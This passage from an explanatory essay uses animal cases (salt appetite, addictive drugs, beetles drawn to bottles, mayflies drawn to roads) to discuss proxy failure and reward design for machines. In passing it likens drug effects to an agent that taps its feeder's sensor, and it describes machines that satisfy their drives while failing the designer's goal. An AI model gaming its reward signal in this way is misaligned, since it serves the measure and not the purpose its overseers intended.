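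Salt appetite can fail in the same way. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) describes how rats short of sodium choose between salts. They largely reject potassium chloride, but rats without previous experience can't distinguish lithium chloride from sodium chloride (table salt) and drink both equally readily. This is probably because the nerve fibres that detect sodium also respond to lithium. Lithium doesn't relieve the shortage and can make the rats ill.

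Duriez and colleagues' simulated agents first estimate from taste that sodium and lithium will have the same effect on the body, then correct the estimate based on the actual effect. A rat can make the same correction if it survives its first drink, but an adult mayfly does not live long enough to learn what happened to its eggs.

### How drugs interfere with wanting and learning

Addictive drugs act directly on the brain systems that respond to rewards and their cues. In ordinary learning, the prediction error shrinks as the animal comes to expect the reward, and the estimate stops rising. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed in 2004 that drugs such as cocaine add an amount $d$ to the error that no prediction can cancel. For a single cue followed by a single outcome, this becomes:

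$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha \max(r - V + d,\; d)$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$. A food reward of 1 ($r = 1$, $d = 0$) raises the cue's value towards 1, where it stays. A drug with no real benefit ($r = 0$, $d = 1$) adds 0.1 to the cue's value with every dose, so the value is 10 after 100 doses and 20 after 200, and it never levels off. In the overeating simulation, by contrast, a constant bonus for tasty food raised the level at which the agent stopped eating by a fixed amount.

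This is a corrupted learning signal in the strict sense. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction*, a review of addiction research, quotes Hyman's description of addiction as a "pathological usurpation" of the processes that normally support reward learning. But corrupted learning is probably not the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats learned that one cue came before a second, which came before sugar. The researchers then gave some of the rats repeated large doses of amphetamine and tested them a month later. They also tested rats after a single dose.

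Both treatments increased the response of neurons in the ventral pallidum, mostly to the second cue. If this increase came from learning from a larger prediction error, the rats should have needed more pairings of the cues with sugar before it appeared. The need-scaling formula predicts an immediate change. With a sugar reward of 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 2$, the first cue has a value of $\gamma r = 0.9$ and the second $\kappa r = 2$. Zhang and colleagues argue that the same mechanism could make people with an addiction strongly want a drug they no longer enjoy or expect to enjoy.

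Direct brain stimulation can even attract an animal to something that hurts it. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used light to activate neurons in the amygdala when rats encountered a particular object or reward. Depending on what the researchers paired with the light, the rats pursued only sugar, pursued only cocaine, or repeatedly touched a rod that gave them painful shocks. In a different procedure, which taught rats to fear a cue, the same kind of stimulation increased their defensive reactions, so it didn't simply feel good in every situation.

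These cases resemble an agent that taps the sensor on its feeder, because the drug or the light changes the internal signal without supplying what the signal normally tracks. The beetle's bottle is more like lava on a map of grass and dirt. The signal works as usual, but the object was absent from the conditions that the designer considered or in which the beetle evolved.

### Do many goals protect against a bad proxy?

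John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that Goodhart's law threatens any system that pursues a goal through an imperfect measure. Once incentives or selection depend on the measure, they create pressure to raise it in ways that don't serve the goal, as when teachers teach only what a test covers. John and colleagues call the result *proxy failure* and apply the argument to brains, economies and ecosystems.

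They also discuss what limits it, and note that the failure is often only partial. They cite a study of a spider whose males offer females food wrapped in silk. Some males wrap something worthless instead. Females accept these gifts too, but tend to end the mating sooner, so males gain less by cheating than they otherwise would. The silk parcel remains a useful proxy partly because the female later checks the contents.

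Drugs and very tasty food are better examples of the pressure that John and colleagues describe than the bottles and roads are, because sellers earn more from products that people crave, whether or not the products are good for them. Nobody designed beer bottles to attract beetles, and the mayflies' preference for polarised light didn't make the light a worse sign of water. People made the bottles and roads for other reasons. Removing the sellers' incentive might therefore help with drugs, but there is no comparable incentive to remove for asphalt.

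In a commentary on this argument, *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) propose that having many goals protects people. The brain has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, and people also learn many other goals. Each goal is a rough proxy for evolutionary fitness, and together they are a better one as long as none dominates. People can also form new goals when an existing one proves unproductive. In this view, addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on a single goal. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues make the same argument for beliefs, since a person with several ways of looking at a problem is less likely to persist with a bad one.

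The idea is plausible for ordinary excess. A person who enjoys eating but also wants to sleep, work and see friends has reasons to stop eating. It is less plausible for the traps. A beetle can have separate drives to mate, feed and avoid injury, but only its mating system identifies females, so the other drives can't correct a mistaken identification. Those drives could still make the beetle leave, but the one attacked by ants apparently stayed. A second test for the *same* goal, such as whether the surface feels wet, would help the mayfly more than additional goals would.

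Lithium is a more favourable case. A rat that drinks it and feels ill can learn to avoid the taste, so the system that protects the rat from poison corrects an error in the system that seeks salt. But the rat learns this only after making the mistake, and only because illness gives it separate information about the drink.

Addiction is the most important test of the claim, but here the claim is partly circular. Saying that a person is healthy while many goals stay in balance, and addicted when one dominates, describes the problem without explaining why the balance failed. Separate goals protect against a fault in one of them, but if they all compete through the same system, a drug that distorts how that system compares them can defeat them together. Suppose food, company and a drug have pulls of 4, 3 and 2. If the drug multiplies its own pull by 5, to 10, it wins no matter how many other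 goals have pulls of 4 or less.

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also recommend diversity among individuals, including a variety of AI systems with different objectives. This may protect a population. If some mayflies respond less strongly to asphalt, their offspring can continue the species even if the others fail to reproduce. Diversity doesn't help the mayflies that are drawn to the road, however, and a designer with a single powerful machine has no other systems to fall back on.

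### How far evolution is a guide

In the optimal reward framework, what counts as a good reward depends on the range of environments in which a learner has to succeed. Rats evolved in environments where salt was sometimes scarce, but mayflies evolved without asphalt roads. The lever experiment is therefore strong evidence that an individual can deal immediately with a need it has never experienced, provided that earlier generations faced that need. It gives much less reason to expect a good response to something new to the species. To copy the rat's success, a machine's designer would have to include the relevant need in advance or train the machine in worlds where it occurs.

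Evolution's trial and error was slow, took many lives, and gave poor feedback. The error signal was death or failure to reproduce, which comes too late to help the animal and barely shows which drive was at fault. If a thousand beetles die without offspring, some may have preferred bottles to mates, and others may have starved or been eaten. Selection can weaken the preference for bottles only if beetles differ in it for inherited reasons, and even then it takes generations. A designer who notices a failure has a large advantage, because they can inspect the one machine and change its reward the same day.

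The evidence is also skewed because the animals alive today come from the lineages that survived. If 1,024 lineages each had an even chance of surviving any major change in their environment, one would be left on average after ten changes. A lineage that survived all ten would still have only an even chance of surviving the next. Real lineages do differ in how well their drives work, so survival is some evidence of good design. But a comparison that includes only living species will overstate how robust biological motivation is.

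Finally, fitness is a poor substitute for what a designer wants. A drive to compete for mates or defend territory can raise an animal's fitness, but would be useless or dangerous in a delivery robot. The standard for failure also differs. People who use contraception satisfy a drive without serving the reproductive function it evolved for, but they don't see this as a failure because maximising their number of descendants was never their goal. A designer does care whether a machine's drives serve their intended function, so a machine could satisfy every drive it had and still fail by the designer's standard.
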